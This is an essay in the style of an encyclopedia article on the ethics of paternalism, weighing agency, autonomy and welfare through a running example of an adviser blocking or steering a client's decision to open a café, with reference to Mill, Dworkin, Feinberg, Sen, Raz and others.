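# Human agency and welfare: is it wrong to reduce people's agency for their own good?

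## What it means to reduce someone's agency for their benefit

Paternalism is interference with a person's liberty or autonomy without their consent, in the belief that it will do them good. A state acts paternalistically when it makes drivers wear seat belts for their own safety, and so does a doctor who keeps a grim diagnosis from a patient to spare him distress. The word comes from the Latin for father, and Grill (2012) recounts in *Paternalism* that writers of the late nineteenth century used it mostly for the benevolence of the powerful, such as that of kings towards their subjects or factory owners towards their workers. Philosophers now apply it to benevolent restraint between any two parties.

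Begon observes in *Recent Work on Paternalism* that many people resent others interfering in their lives for their own good, yet want the state to prohibit slavery contracts, forbid the sale of heroin and require seat belts. Few philosophers now hold that paternalism is always wrong, all things considered. The usual objection is that it is pro tanto wrong, meaning that there is a real reason against it, which stronger reasons can outweigh. It is less obvious what that reason could be, since the person may well end up better off.

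Suppose Nadia wants to put her savings into a café, and her financial adviser correctly expects it to fail. In the first version of the story, her bank requires the adviser's countersignature on large transfers, and the adviser blocks the plan by refusing to sign. In the second, the adviser secretly steers her, putting stories of bankrupt cafés first and leaving out the encouraging figures until she drops the idea. In the third, the adviser argues with her openly and convinces her. In the fourth, Nadia is sick of the question and asks the adviser to decide for her, and the adviser decides against the café. In all four versions, she keeps her savings and her life goes better than it would have with the café.

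### Agency and its neighbours

According to the standard conception presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, agency is the exercise of a capacity to act intentionally, which is closely tied to acting for reasons. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023), a paper on when influence over people is unethical, adopts a similar account, in which a person exercises agency when she intends what she does and her own reasoning helps bring it about. Reducing her agency means disrupting the link between that reasoning and what she does. Someone can weaken this link without breaking it, so agency comes in degrees. Nadia, for example, can have a lot of agency over what she eats for lunch and very little over her savings.

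Agency differs from freedom, if freedom means having options. In John Locke's example, someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a person he longs to see, and locks the door. The man wakes and enjoys the company so much that he wants to stay. He is not free to leave, but his agency over staying is intact because he is doing what he wants. Conversely, a person can have every option open but have her agency reduced when someone tricks her into taking a particular one.

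Autonomy means self-government, but arguments about paternalism tend to switch between several senses of the word. The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished four, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) lists as the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of governing oneself, a personal ideal, and a set of rights that express one's sovereignty over oneself. Nadia has the capacity if she can understand and weigh what a café would cost her, and she is in the condition when she exercises that capacity effectively. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998) suggests that the capacity underlies the other three senses. The ideal is something to aspire to, and perhaps nobody reaches it. The right is a claim on other people, in this case that the adviser leave the decision to her. Feinberg thought everyone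 has this right of personal sovereignty, and *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (Arneson 2005) explains that he based his case against much paternalism on it.

The senses matter because evidence about one can be mistaken for evidence about another. When the adviser refuses to sign, Nadia keeps her capacity for self-government but cannot exercise it on this occasion. If she has the right, the adviser has infringed it. A bad plan for a café may show that Nadia falls short of the ideal, but it does not show that she lacks the capacity, let alone the right.

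Autonomy also requires more than agency does. Most accounts require competence, including rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, meaning that the desires a person acts on must in some sense be her own. A smoker who lights a cigarette to calm her nerves acts intentionally and for a reason. But if she is addicted and wishes she did not want the cigarette, many philosophers would say that she is not autonomous about smoking, though she is still an autonomous person in general.

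Finally, *Sense of Agency* (Haggard, 2026) distinguishes the feeling of controlling one's actions, and events through them, from the facts about who did what. The feeling can be wrong in either direction. After damage to the frontal lobes, some patients reach for objects with a hand whose movements they experience as involuntary. Some people with psychosis feel that they control events they have no influence on. Coercion also seems to weaken the feeling. In the standard experiment, a participant presses a key, which sounds a tone a quarter of a second later, and judges the press and the tone to be closer together in time than they were. This compression shrinks under coercion. The perceived timing of a tone is too little evidence for conclusions about life plans, but the distinction between feeling and fact matters for steering, because Nadia may feel wholly in charge of a decision that her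 adviser engineered.

### Paternalism, soft and hard, weak and strong

Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, breaks the concept into three conditions. A person X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing (or omitting) Z when:

1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. X acts without Y's consent;
3. X acts only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare, or keep it from falling, or in some other way promote Y's interests, values or good.

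Interference is the hardest of these to define. It includes threats of force, lies, and withholding information that a person has a right to. Dworkin also describes a less clear case, in which a father who doubts one child's financial sense leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to see what liberty the father interfered with. Similarly, if Nadia had asked her adviser for a personal loan, the adviser could have refused without clearly interfering with her liberty. Interference seems to require that the decision was the person's own to make, and Grill thinks the problem of determining which decisions are a person's own is largely unsolved.

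The consent condition is met even when a person doesn't know what is being done to her, because she then neither consents nor objects. Real policies usually have several motives. A ban on drunk driving, for example, has a paternalist reason, protecting drunk drivers, and a non-paternalist one, protecting everyone else on the road. Some philosophers therefore prefer to call reasons paternalist rather than actions. This lets someone support the ban while refusing to count the drivers' own good in its favour.

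Soft paternalism permits interference only where a choice may be uninformed or involuntary. Hard paternalism permits it, at least sometimes, even when the choice is informed and voluntary. The standard example is a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. In Dworkin's version, the man speaks only Japanese, so nobody can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows the bridge is damaged. If he knows and means to kill himself, the soft paternalist must let him go, but a hard paternalist may keep holding him.

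The bridge example comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which permits less interference than some later versions do. Mill lets an officer or passer-by seize the man if the bridge is known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". If there is only a danger of harm, Mill says others should only warn him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to reflect. A café that will very probably fail is only a danger, so under Mill's rule the adviser may warn Nadia but must then sign.

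Feinberg's soft paternalism covers more cases, because it protects people from the harmful consequences of involuntary choices generally, and he set a high standard for a fully voluntary choice. Begon lists his conditions: nobody is coercing the person, she knows the relevant facts, she is not in a disturbed emotional state, her reasoning contains no mistake, and she has considered the matter carefully. Few decisions meet all five, and Feinberg accordingly treated voluntariness as a matter of degree. The scope of soft paternalism therefore depends on how voluntary a choice must be before others should leave it alone. If that threshold is high enough, soft paternalism applies even to ordinary risky decisions, including almost anyone's decision to open a café.

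Weak and strong paternalism differ in whether they accept the person's own ends. A weak paternalist will interfere with the means people choose when those means are likely to defeat their ends. If a driver prefers safety to convenience, a weak paternalist can make him wear a seatbelt. A strong paternalist will also override ends that seem mistaken or irrational, and so will force a motorcyclist to wear a helmet even if she would rather feel the wind in her hair than be safer. Dworkin also gives the example of a man about to jump from a window. A weak paternalist may restrain him if he believes he will float gently down, but only a strong paternalist may restrain him if he is jumping because he thinks it important to be spontaneous.

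Writers do not use these labels consistently, and some say "soft" and "hard" where Dworkin says "weak" and "strong". But the two distinctions are different. A driver might know the accident figures, value his safety above everything else, and still leave his seat belt off out of laziness. Forcing him to wear it is weak paternalism because it serves his own end, and it is also hard paternalism if his choice was informed and voluntary. In Nadia's case, whether blocking her is weak or strong paternalism depends on why she wants the café. If she sees it as a way to pay for her retirement, the adviser who blocks her is correcting her choice of means. If she wants to run her own café for two years and accepts that she will probably lose the money, the adviser is overruling what she cares about.

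### What it is to be better off

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Well-Being*). Hedonists hold that welfare consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it consists in the fulfilment of the person's desires, and many give priority to desires about the shape of her life as a whole, or to those she would have if she knew all the facts. Objective-list theorists hold that things such as knowledge or friendship can be good for a person apart from any pleasure they bring or desires they satisfy.

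The theories agree that Nadia could be better off without the café, but for different reasons. A hedonist would say she gains mostly by avoiding the misery of bankruptcy. A desire theorist has to weigh her frustrated wish, possibly a dear one, against the other things she wants that her savings will let her do. An objective-list theorist may count autonomy itself as a good, in which case the adviser who blocks her also takes away something good for her. She is then better off only if the savings were worth more to her than what she lost. Dworkin makes the related point that once a person's good includes respect for her as an independent agent, whether paternalism benefits her is no longer a purely empirical question.

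A theory of welfare doesn't by itself determine whether the adviser may interfere. Someone could believe that most people are badly wrong about what is good for them and still think that no one else may interfere.

### Five routes to less agency

SHAPE, a paper by Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, is mainly for designers of algorithmic systems that influence people, such as recommender systems and language models. The title stands for five families of objection to influence: secrecy, harm, agency, privacy, and exogeneity, their term for influence that serves interests other than the influenced person's. They describe five ways influence can reduce agency and warn that these ways probably overlap.

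Influence can remove options, as when a self-driving car prevents its driver from taking a route she would otherwise have taken. A designer can get the same result by never building the control the driver would need. Because she would otherwise have taken the route, losing that option could reduce her agency, even though Locke's man lost no agency when he was locked in a room he had no wish to leave.

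One way to influence people's choices is to attach penalties or offers to their options. Penalties range from wasted time or friends' disapproval to a kidnapper's violence, and a severe enough penalty amounts to removing the option. Offers make one option more attractive than the rest. They are often innocent, as salaries are. On one view, an incentive is wrong only if it leads someone to choose for "the wrong sort of reason".

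Influence can happen without consent. Consent plausibly makes the moral difference between strenuous exercise and forced labour, even where the physical effort is the same. Influence can also bypass reason by tailoring how information appears to a particular person, burying relevant facts under irrelevant ones, withholding facts, repeating a claim until it sounds true, or exploiting fear. Finally, influence can be hard to resist, as flattery and seduction sometimes are. On one account, a person influenced by means she cannot resist is not morally responsible for what she does.

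The list works better as a set of warning signs of reduced agency than as sufficient conditions for it. Someone who takes a job for the salary has reasoned about the salary and acted on her conclusion, so the offer changed her reasons without reducing her agency. Unsolicited advice is given without consent, but it need not interfere with the link between a person's reasoning and her actions. Lack of consent seems more like part of what makes a loss of agency wrong than a separate way of causing one.

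In the same passage, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues present both sides of the dispute over whether such losses matter when the person benefits. They report that many writers consider human agency intrinsically valuable, meaning valuable for its own sake, so reducing it may be wrong even when this is done paternalistically and improves the person's welfare. On some views, disregarding someone's competence to decide fails to appreciate her as a rational agent, or even degrades her. Reducing her agency may also be wrong because it gives her interests less weight than another party's. The opposing view is that agency is often valuable instrumentally, for what it leads to, and that rational people often don't object to influence that reduces it. For example, people follow recipes, and students work through a curriculum that someone else prescribed.

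The passage reports these positions in a few sentences without arguing for them, consistent with the authors' stated aim of not resolving normative disagreements. The recipe and curriculum examples show that people accept less agency when it gets them something they want. But a cook chooses to use a recipe, so it takes more argument to extend this point to the adviser who refuses to sign.

### The four versions compared

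| What the adviser does | Does it reduce Nadia's agency? | Is it paternalist? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the transfer | Yes | Yes |
| Steers her by arranging what she sees | Yes | Yes, if it interferes with her autonomy, which is open to dispute |
| Argues with her openly | No | No |
| Decides at her request | Yes, over the café | No |

Blocking meets all of Dworkin's conditions for paternalism. It also stops Nadia's reasoning from determining what she does, because her decision has no effect. If the adviser instead refused to sign because the savings earn the adviser a yearly fee, Nadia would lose just as much agency, but the refusal would not be paternalistic.

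Steering is harder to classify. The adviser picked the materials so that Nadia's reasoning could reach only one conclusion, and selective presentation and withholding facts are textbook ways of bypassing reason. Yet she still reasons and acts on her conclusion, so one might say that the link between her reasoning and her actions is intact. Whether steering is also paternalism depends on the interference condition. Dworkin considers a test on which a hidden nudge limits a person's autonomy if, once she knew of it, she would reject its influence and it would stop working on her. Nadia would very likely be furious and look up the missing figures. Grill points out, however, that choices always have to be presented in some arrangement, and that an arrangement that truly does not interfere is merely benevolent. That may excuse an adviser who only puts the gloomy figures first, but it does little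 to excuse one who hides the encouraging ones, if Nadia had a right to see them.

Open argument doesn't reduce Nadia's agency, because it changes what she does only through her own reasoning. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that influencing someone into an action reduces her agency over whether to perform it. Taken literally, that would include persuading her with a good argument. But that reading fits poorly with their definition, and elsewhere they mention rational persuasion as a form of influence that many regard as acceptable.

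When Nadia asks the adviser to decide, she delegates, meaning that she chooses to hand over the decision. Her consent rules out paternalism, just as Grill says it does when people hire a professional to manage their finances. But her own reasoning about cafés no longer determines what happens to her money, so she has less agency over that question, even though she exercised agency in giving it up. It could become paternalism if she changed her mind a week later and the adviser still refused to sign. People can normally withdraw such consent at any time. But Odysseus told his sailors in advance to ignore his pleas when the Sirens sang, and most readers think the sailors were right to leave him tied to the mast. Grill calls it an open and difficult question when, and for how long, a person may bind her later self in this way.

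Delegation, then, reduces agency without paternalism. Paternalism can also occur without reducing agency. Doctors who give blood to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness, knowing that her religion forbids it, treat her paternalistically on most understandings of the word. But she is not reasoning or acting at the time, so they do not disturb any link between her reasoning and her actions. If they wrong her, they do so by violating her autonomy, understood as a right.

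## Whether agency is good in itself

Nadia keeps the same savings whether her adviser blocks the café or talks her out of it. If the block still deprives her of something, a natural explanation is that she has lost agency and that agency has intrinsic value. Several philosophers have defended this idea, but they disagree about what kind of value agency has, and the answer affects whether the adviser has done anything wrong.

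### Three claims about agency and welfare

Imagine two women whose lives contain equal amounts of pleasure, friendship, knowledge and every other good except agency. Anna gained these goods through her own decisions, while Beth's family arranged everything for her and happened to choose well. Is Anna's life better?

If agency is part of welfare, then Anna's life is better for her. In *Autonomy and Options*, Steven Wall makes a similar assumption about autonomy, by which he means leading one's life largely on one's own terms. He counts autonomy as one of several goods, along with knowledge and achievement, and thinks it benefits people even if they don't value it. He acknowledges that others think it benefits only people who value it.

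Agency might instead have value beyond welfare. Anna's life could then be more admirable than Beth's without being better for Anna. Wall cites a writer who describes autonomy as an excellence that people rarely perfect, and remarks that such an excellence might make a life finer without adding to anyone's well-being.

Or agency might matter only as a cause of welfare. Then the two lives are equally good, because the example holds all the effects of agency fixed. As Darwall points out in *Value of Autonomy*, a follower of Jeremy Bentham, who thought pleasure was the only good, has to accept this. She can still care a great deal about agency in practice if she thinks adults who run their own lives tend to enjoy them more.

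### Using one's own judgement

Mill called the third chapter of *On Liberty* "Of Individuality, as One of the Elements of Well-Being", and he complained there that most people see no "intrinsic worth" in individual spontaneity. His argument has three main premises:

1. People exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only when they make a choice, and someone who merely follows custom makes none.
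2. These faculties are like muscles, which grow stronger only with use.
3. It matters what kind of person someone is, as well as what she does.

Mill concedes that other people might guide a man down a good path and keep him out of harm's way without his using any of these faculties. But he asks, "what will be his comparative worth as a human being?" To support the third premise, he imagines automatons in human form that could build houses, fight battles and even say prayers. He thinks exchanging people for them would be a considerable loss, although the work would still get done.

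The muscle premise is a claim about consequences, namely that practising judgement now improves it later. The third premise is about intrinsic value, but "worth as a human being" sounds more like value beyond welfare than like the element of well-being in the chapter's title. Mill also gives openly instrumental reasons. One is that people differ in what suits them as much as they do in the shape of their feet, so a life made to someone else's pattern will probably suit them badly. Another is that society learns from people who try unusual ways of living, and even those who would never try them benefit.

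Dworkin's 1971 essay, also called *Paternalism*, separates two arguments in Mill. The first appeals to the goods that free choice leads to. Dworkin thinks it can support only a presumption against paternalism, since other people sometimes do know better. The second appeals to the value of choosing, which doesn't depend on whether one chooses wisely. This second argument includes Mill's best-known line, that a person's own way of laying out his life is best "because it is his own mode", though Mill adds the condition that the person has a tolerable amount of common sense and experience.

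People can use their faculties without getting their way, which is a problem for the argument. *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* raises this objection to a similar defence of autonomy, arguing that exercising one's rational capacities is a mental activity that even a slave with no real options can do. By the time the adviser blocks the transfer, Nadia may have used her faculties a great deal in studying rents, comparing suppliers, weighing the café against her retirement and making up her mind. She uses them much less if she tells the adviser to decide for her, yet hardly anyone objects to that.

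A defender of Mill could reply that his list of faculties includes the firmness and self-control to hold to a decision. Nadia would need both to run a café, so she does lose something if it never opens. But what she loses seems to be practice, which she could get by running a market stall.

Some critics worry that prizing autonomy crowds out family ties, loyalty and tradition. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative dimensions of autonomy* gives the usual reply, that autonomy need not be the only value. Mill would agree at least in part, since he thought custom deserved some deference as evidence of what earlier people had learned. But if autonomy is one value among several, the others can sometimes outweigh it.

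### Doing things and having them happen

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick describes an experience machine. A person floats in a tank while electrodes in her brain give her whatever experiences she would like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. Once inside, she believes it is really happening. Nozick expects most readers to refuse to plug in, and the first reason he gives is that people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. If they are right to want this, something matters besides how life feels from the inside, and acting is a good candidate.

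Readers may refuse simply because they are attached to the lives they already have. Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested this by asking people to imagine they were already in such a machine and could leave. In one version, nearly half preferred to stay. Even a firm refusal doesn't show that agency in particular matters to the reader, because someone in the tank also loses her real friends and most of her true beliefs. Nadia loses neither when her adviser refuses to sign.

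Nozick also imagined a "result machine," which fits Nadia's case better. It would produce in the real world any result that its user would have produced, so people could read the novel. He found this disturbing too, because the machine would be living its user's life for her.

Wall describes a similar case that involves no machinery. A person has almost no options but is lucky enough to lead the life she would choose if she could. Wall thinks her life lacks something, because she can't shape it herself. In another of his cases, someone deliberates carefully among several options and picks the best, then learns that it was the only one available. Wall expects her to feel that her choice lacked something significant, even though she would have made the same decision if the other options had been real.

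These cases are better evidence than the tank because they take away control and leave the rest of life unchanged. They would also apply to Nadia if she gave up the café on her own and later learned that the adviser would never have signed. Still, they rely on the reader's reaction. Wall acknowledges that he assumes autonomy's place in well-being without arguing for it. A follower of Bentham who feels nothing missing in the lucky life has no reason here to change her mind.

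### Goals other than one's own welfare

In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, his 1984 Dewey Lectures, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen considers people in terms of both well-being and agency, and holds that neither perspective can subsume the other. The distinction assumes that people have reasons to pursue goals besides their own well-being. According to Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development*, Sen later combined this distinction with another, between what a person achieves and what she is free to achieve.

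Suppose Nadia wants the café mainly so that lonely pensioners on her street have somewhere to meet, and accepts that she will be poorer for it. If the adviser blocks her, her well-being goes up, but her agency goal fails because the pensioners get no café. She also loses the freedom to pursue that goal. She gains no freedom to live well, since she could have kept her savings anyway. An adviser who reports only that Nadia is better off covers Sen's well-being perspective but leaves out his agency perspective.

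Sen also thinks that freedom can matter even when it makes no difference to what happens. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (Gustafsson 2019) recounts Sen's example of two people who both end up starving. One has no food, while the other could eat but chooses not to for religious reasons. Sen thinks the second person is better placed overall. The cases differ in more than choice, since only the second person is living up to his religion. But even if both were equally devout, only the one with access to food could fast. Sen notes that one might therefore describe their outcomes differently, as fasting and mere starvation. Gustafsson observes that this description still depends on what each person could have done instead.

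G. A. Cohen objected that Sen has an "athletic" image of the person, on which people live well only to the extent that they actively choose most parts of their lives. Philip Pettit (2001) reports the objection and thinks it would be damaging if accurate. Someone vaccinated as a baby, for example, is better off without having chosen anything. But the objection works only against the view that every benefit requires choice. Agency could still be one part of a good life, alongside benefits people don't choose, such as vaccination. Giri rejects the split between agency and well-being, and wants more attention to how people develop themselves.

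A bigger problem with applying Sen's distinction to Nadia's case is that a person's agency goals, in Sen's sense, can be achieved without the person exercising any agency. If a charity opens a café for the pensioners next week, Nadia's goal is achieved even if she stays at home. The distinction gives good reason to think that people care about more than their own welfare, but we need a further argument to show that acting on one's own reasoning is good in itself.

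### Whether rejecting options is a kind of achievement

*Why Value Autonomy?* (Hurka 1987) argues from the premise that agency is intrinsically good and consists in intentionally making things the case. Someone who picks one of ten options and someone who has only that option both bring about the same thing. But the person with ten options also brings about the rejection of the other nine, so she determines more about the world and exercises more agency.

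This explains why it matters how Nadia comes to keep her savings. If the adviser convinces her, she considers opening the café and decides against it, so it is her doing that the café doesn't open. If the adviser blocks her, it is the adviser's doing. Her bank balance is the same either way, but she has brought about more if she is convinced.

But the argument seems to make good agency too easy to obtain. Sen, whom Gustafsson quotes, imagines a car buyer who is offered a second car much like the first but with a defective gearbox. If every rejection counts, nine such cars would give the buyer nine more exercises of agency, but it is hard to believe they would make her life any better. Hurka's defenders could say that rejecting a defective car counts for less than rejecting a serious alternative, but they would then need to explain which rejections count.

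Gustafsson argues that no account will work if the value is supposed to lie in freedom of choice. He defends five conditions that he thinks must hold if such freedom is intrinsically valuable:

1. If rational people may differ over which of two options to prefer, having both offers better freedom of choice than having only one.
2. Adding options that every rational person must like less than one already available does not improve it.
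3. Adding options never makes it worse.
4. No situation with a single option offers better freedom of choice than any other situation with a single option.
5. The relation "at least as good freedom of choice as" is transitive, so if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.

The conditions can't all be true, though each looks reasonable. Consider three options: buying insurance, going without it, and getting the same insurance free. Rational people may differ over whether to buy insurance or go without, so by condition 1, having both of those options offers better freedom of choice than having only the option to buy. By condition 3, having all three options is at least as good as having those two. Everyone should prefer free insurance to the other two options, so condition 2 implies that having all three is no better than having only free insurance. By condition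 5, these comparisons together imply that having only free insurance offers better freedom of choice than having only the option to buy. That contradicts condition 4, because neither situation involves any choice.

Gustafsson concludes that freedom of choice has no intrinsic value, though he accepts that it is often useful. A follower of Hurka can avoid this conclusion by rejecting condition 2, because someone who turns down a bad option has still turned it down. They would then have to say that the car with the defective gearbox does add something.

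The proof is less of a problem for Mill because it concerns the value of having a set of options, whereas Mill values the reasoning and acting a person does when she chooses. Nadia could have the same options on two occasions and reason carefully on only one of them. Someone who thinks the value lies in her reasoning can therefore deny that options have intrinsic value and still hold that agency does.

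### Whether the options must be worthwhile

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), thinks autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something worthwhile. He describes an autonomous person as partly the author of her own life, which requires decent options. In his example, a man who has fallen into a pit has only trivial choices left, so he cannot lead his life on his own terms even though nobody is coercing or deceiving him. Raz thinks bad options add nothing to the value of autonomy either. In his view, freely choosing a worthless or wicked pursuit doesn't redeem it, and may even make the person's life worse than if she had ended up in it without choosing.

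Running a café is a worthwhile thing to do, even for someone who is likely to fail at it, so Nadia's agency keeps its value under Raz's limit. If she had planned to put her savings into slot machines instead, Raz could say that her agency over the money adds nothing to her life, and that an adviser who blocks her takes away no valuable agency. The intrinsic value of agency is therefore a weak defence against paternalism in the cases where people are most tempted to interfere. Raz still opposed coercing people out of harmless vices, because coercion, and prison above all, takes away good options along with bad ones.

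Wall argues, against Raz, that some people need access to options that are immoral in some respects to have an adequate range of choice. He also thinks a person can be autonomous while choosing the worthless over the valuable, provided that she sees her options as worthwhile and her will is her own. Raz could accept that such a person is autonomous and still deny that her autonomy has any value. But that denial is hard to reconcile with the thought that a foolish decision was at least hers to make. Someone who finds that thought compelling may be thinking about who was entitled to decide rather than how much good the decision did.

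### When other goods outweigh the loss

If agency has intrinsic value and Nadia's café is worthwhile enough to count, we can illustrate what follows by scoring her life. If the adviser signs and the café fails, she scores 50 for other goods and 10 for agency. If the adviser refuses, she scores 62 for other goods and 2 for agency. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows how to measure agency on the same scale as money or friendship.

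| How agency matters | Adviser signs | Adviser refuses | Refusing is better by |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is part of welfare | 50 + 10 = 60 | 62 + 2 = 64 | 4 |
| It has value beyond welfare | Welfare of 50, plus 10 | Welfare of 62, plus 2 | 4, if the two kinds of value can be added |
| It only causes welfare | 50 | 62 | 12 |

If agency is part of welfare, "less agency but more welfare" means that other goods have outweighed the lost agency. The 8 points Nadia loses are already counted in her total, which still rises, so she can't complain that the adviser overlooked the value of her agency. If agency has value beyond welfare, she gains 12 points of welfare and loses 8 points of something else, and someone has to judge whether the exchange is worth it. If agency is only a means, the scores of 50 and 62 already include its effects, and there is nothing more to subtract.

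An opponent of the block could say that agency is worth more than 10 points. If it were worth more than 15, the adviser should sign. But however much agency is worth, the block would be justified if the café would do enough harm.

There is also reason to think the loss is smaller than 8. Wall holds that people realise autonomy in patterns of living that extend over much of a life. If so, one refused signature does little to reduce Nadia's autonomy unless she had built her life around the café project. A bank that vetoed every large decision she made would reduce it much more.

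Adding may be the wrong way to combine the scores. Perhaps other goods are worth more to people who chose them, in which case one could multiply the scores instead. Nadia would then score 500 if the adviser signs and 124 if the adviser refuses, so the adviser should sign. But an interference that reduced her agency by only one point would give her 558, so the adviser should interfere in that case. Multiplying therefore changes the verdict on this block, but a large enough benefit can still justify some interference.

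Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentions a more extreme possible view, that infringing people's autonomy can never make them better off, just as some believe that putting a person in the experience machine can't. This would rule out beneficial paternalism by definition, and it is very hard to believe. If a driver wears a seat belt only because the law requires it, and the belt saves his life in a crash, he has surely benefited, and he can go on making his own decisions for decades.

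The scores also leave out who or what caused the loss. A flood that ruins the only suitable premises could reduce Nadia's agency as much as the adviser's refusal does. Wall argues that whether an obstacle comes from other people or from nature makes less difference to the value of a person's options than most writers maintain. He may be right about that value, but the adviser's refusal may also wrong Nadia, which a flood cannot do.

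### Promoting agency and respecting it

One can respond to something valuable by promoting it or by respecting it. Promoting a value means bringing about as much of it as possible. Respecting it means not acting against it oneself, even when acting against it would produce more of it overall. Telling one lie to prevent five promotes honesty but does not respect it. Nozick draws this distinction about rights in the same chapter as the experience machine, contrasting minimising violations of rights with treating rights as constraints on what anyone may do.

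Someone who wants to promote Nadia's agency may have good reason to block her. Suppose the café would fail within a year, and she would then have to work evenings for four years to rebuild her savings, with little time to do anything she chose. She might score 10 for agency in the first year and 3 in each of the next four, for a total of 22. If the adviser refuses, she might score 2 in the first year and 8 in each of the others, for a total of 34. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but the pattern is common, because people who lose everything at once often lose control of their lives as well.

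Real arguments for paternalism take this form. Dworkin gives the example of keeping people from drugs that would destroy their minds, because this would also destroy their autonomy. He reads Mill's case against letting people sell themselves into slavery the same way. In his 1971 essay, Dworkin remarks that the part of Mill's argument based on the value of choice allows more paternalism than one might suspect. Begon likewise reports that the worry about excessive interference is especially marked for views that aim to maximise people's autonomous choices. Unless these views require that a choice be harmful, they could permit interference with any choice that isn't autonomous, even if it does trivial harm or none.

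Wall's account of options has a similar implication. Some options are so enticing that people tend to take them even when this conflicts with plans they care about. The Sirens' song is the extreme case, since nobody who hears it can resist. Wall concludes that adding an enticing option can sometimes set back a person's autonomy, and that anyone concerned with her autonomy should in those cases prefer that she have fewer options. He adds that people have an interest in meeting new options and revising their plans, so an adviser can't assume that every temptation is a threat. For Nadia, a café might be an enticing option that ruins her plan to retire, but it might also help her realize that she never wanted to retire.

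How much someone who aims to promote autonomy would interfere depends partly on what an autonomous life is. Wall distinguishes a life in which a person keeps making her own decisions from one that she once autonomously chose, whatever it involves. Mill discussed Mormon women who, he believed, freely entered polygamous marriages that he regarded as a form of slavery. Such a woman's life is autonomous only in the second sense. Wall prefers the first sense when autonomy is part of well-being, because otherwise her later lack of freedom would not count as a loss. But the more an adviser values ongoing autonomy, the more reason there is to stop people from choosing to give it up.

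Respecting people's agency is different from promoting it. Wall mentions the widespread belief that a doctor must respect a patient's autonomous refusal of life-saving treatment, even when the treatment would clearly be in the patient's interests. Overriding the refusal might give the patient thirty more years of making her own decisions. If the doctor should still accept her refusal, the reason can't be that accepting it produces more agency. Andreas Mogensen argues in *Once More Without Feeling* that there could be an autonomous individual with no welfare at all, for whom nothing could go well or badly, and that its autonomy could still merit respect.

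An adviser who respects Nadia's agency must therefore sign, or at least has a reason to sign that remains even if the block would leave her with more agency over five years. Only this attitude constrains the adviser. It also needs more defence than the belief that agency is good, because it can seem perverse to let Nadia lose so much agency out of regard for her agency. Telling one lie to prevent five wrongs one person for the sake of others, whereas the block would reduce Nadia's agency now so that she has more of it later. The explanation of the constraint must therefore depend on who may make that trade for her, and one proposal is that she has a right to the final say.

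## Whether people have a right to decide about their own good

If Nadia has a right to the final say over her savings, an adviser who blocks the transfer wrongs her even if the block leaves her richer, happier and more in control of her life five years from now. Similarly, a neighbour who breaks into a house and cleans the kitchen wrongs the homeowner, even if the kitchen ends up cleaner, because the neighbour had no right to clean it.

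### Feinberg's sovereign individual

Joel Feinberg defended a right to decide about one's own good in *Harm to Self* (1986), the third volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*. A person's life, he wrote, "belongs to him and to no one else", so that person must decide what happens to it, for better or worse, when the interests of others are not directly involved. Feinberg modelled this personal sovereignty on the sovereignty of nations. If a country bases its economic policy on bad arithmetic, its neighbours still may not send in troops to correct it. He thought Mill had opposed paternalism only because of its results, and he wanted an objection that would hold whatever the results were.

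This right bears on who may reduce Nadia's agency now to give her more later. In Feinberg's view, Nadia today is the rightful caretaker of her future self. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Richard Arneson illustrates this with young adults who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older smokers tend to regret it. If their choice is voluntary enough, their future regret gives nobody else the authority to stop them. Likewise, Nadia is entitled to risk the lean years that would follow if her café failed. One might object that the older Nadia, who will be working evenings to rebuild her savings, has no say in this choice, but she hasn't authorized the adviser to choose for her either.

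For Feinberg, the right protects only choices that are voluntary enough, and he required a choice to be more voluntary when the possible harm was graver or harder to reverse. He also wrote about criminal law in particular, and accepted that a government might tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking. Arneson can find no settled answer in Feinberg's work to whether a private person may exaggerate the dangers of smoking to a friend for her own good. Applying the right to a financial adviser therefore goes beyond what Feinberg claimed. But if Nadia's life belongs to her, it is hard to see why only legislators should have to respect that.

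The strength of the right also matters. It may be absolute, meaning that no other moral reason can ever override it, or pro tanto, meaning that a strong enough reason can. Feinberg held that harm to a consenting adult is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition, but Arneson is unsure whether Feinberg held an equally strong view about other kinds of interference.

### A will that settles the matter

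In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012), Daniel Groll explains what it would mean for a person's decision to be final. In his main example, a stroke patient called Bob needs a feeding tube to survive. Bob understands that the operation carries little risk and would do him a lot of good, but he refuses because he doesn't think it is worth the risk. Carl also needs the tube and refuses it, but he is confused about where he is, has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor, and does not grasp the risks and benefits. He has never been competent to make such decisions, so a surrogate decides for him.

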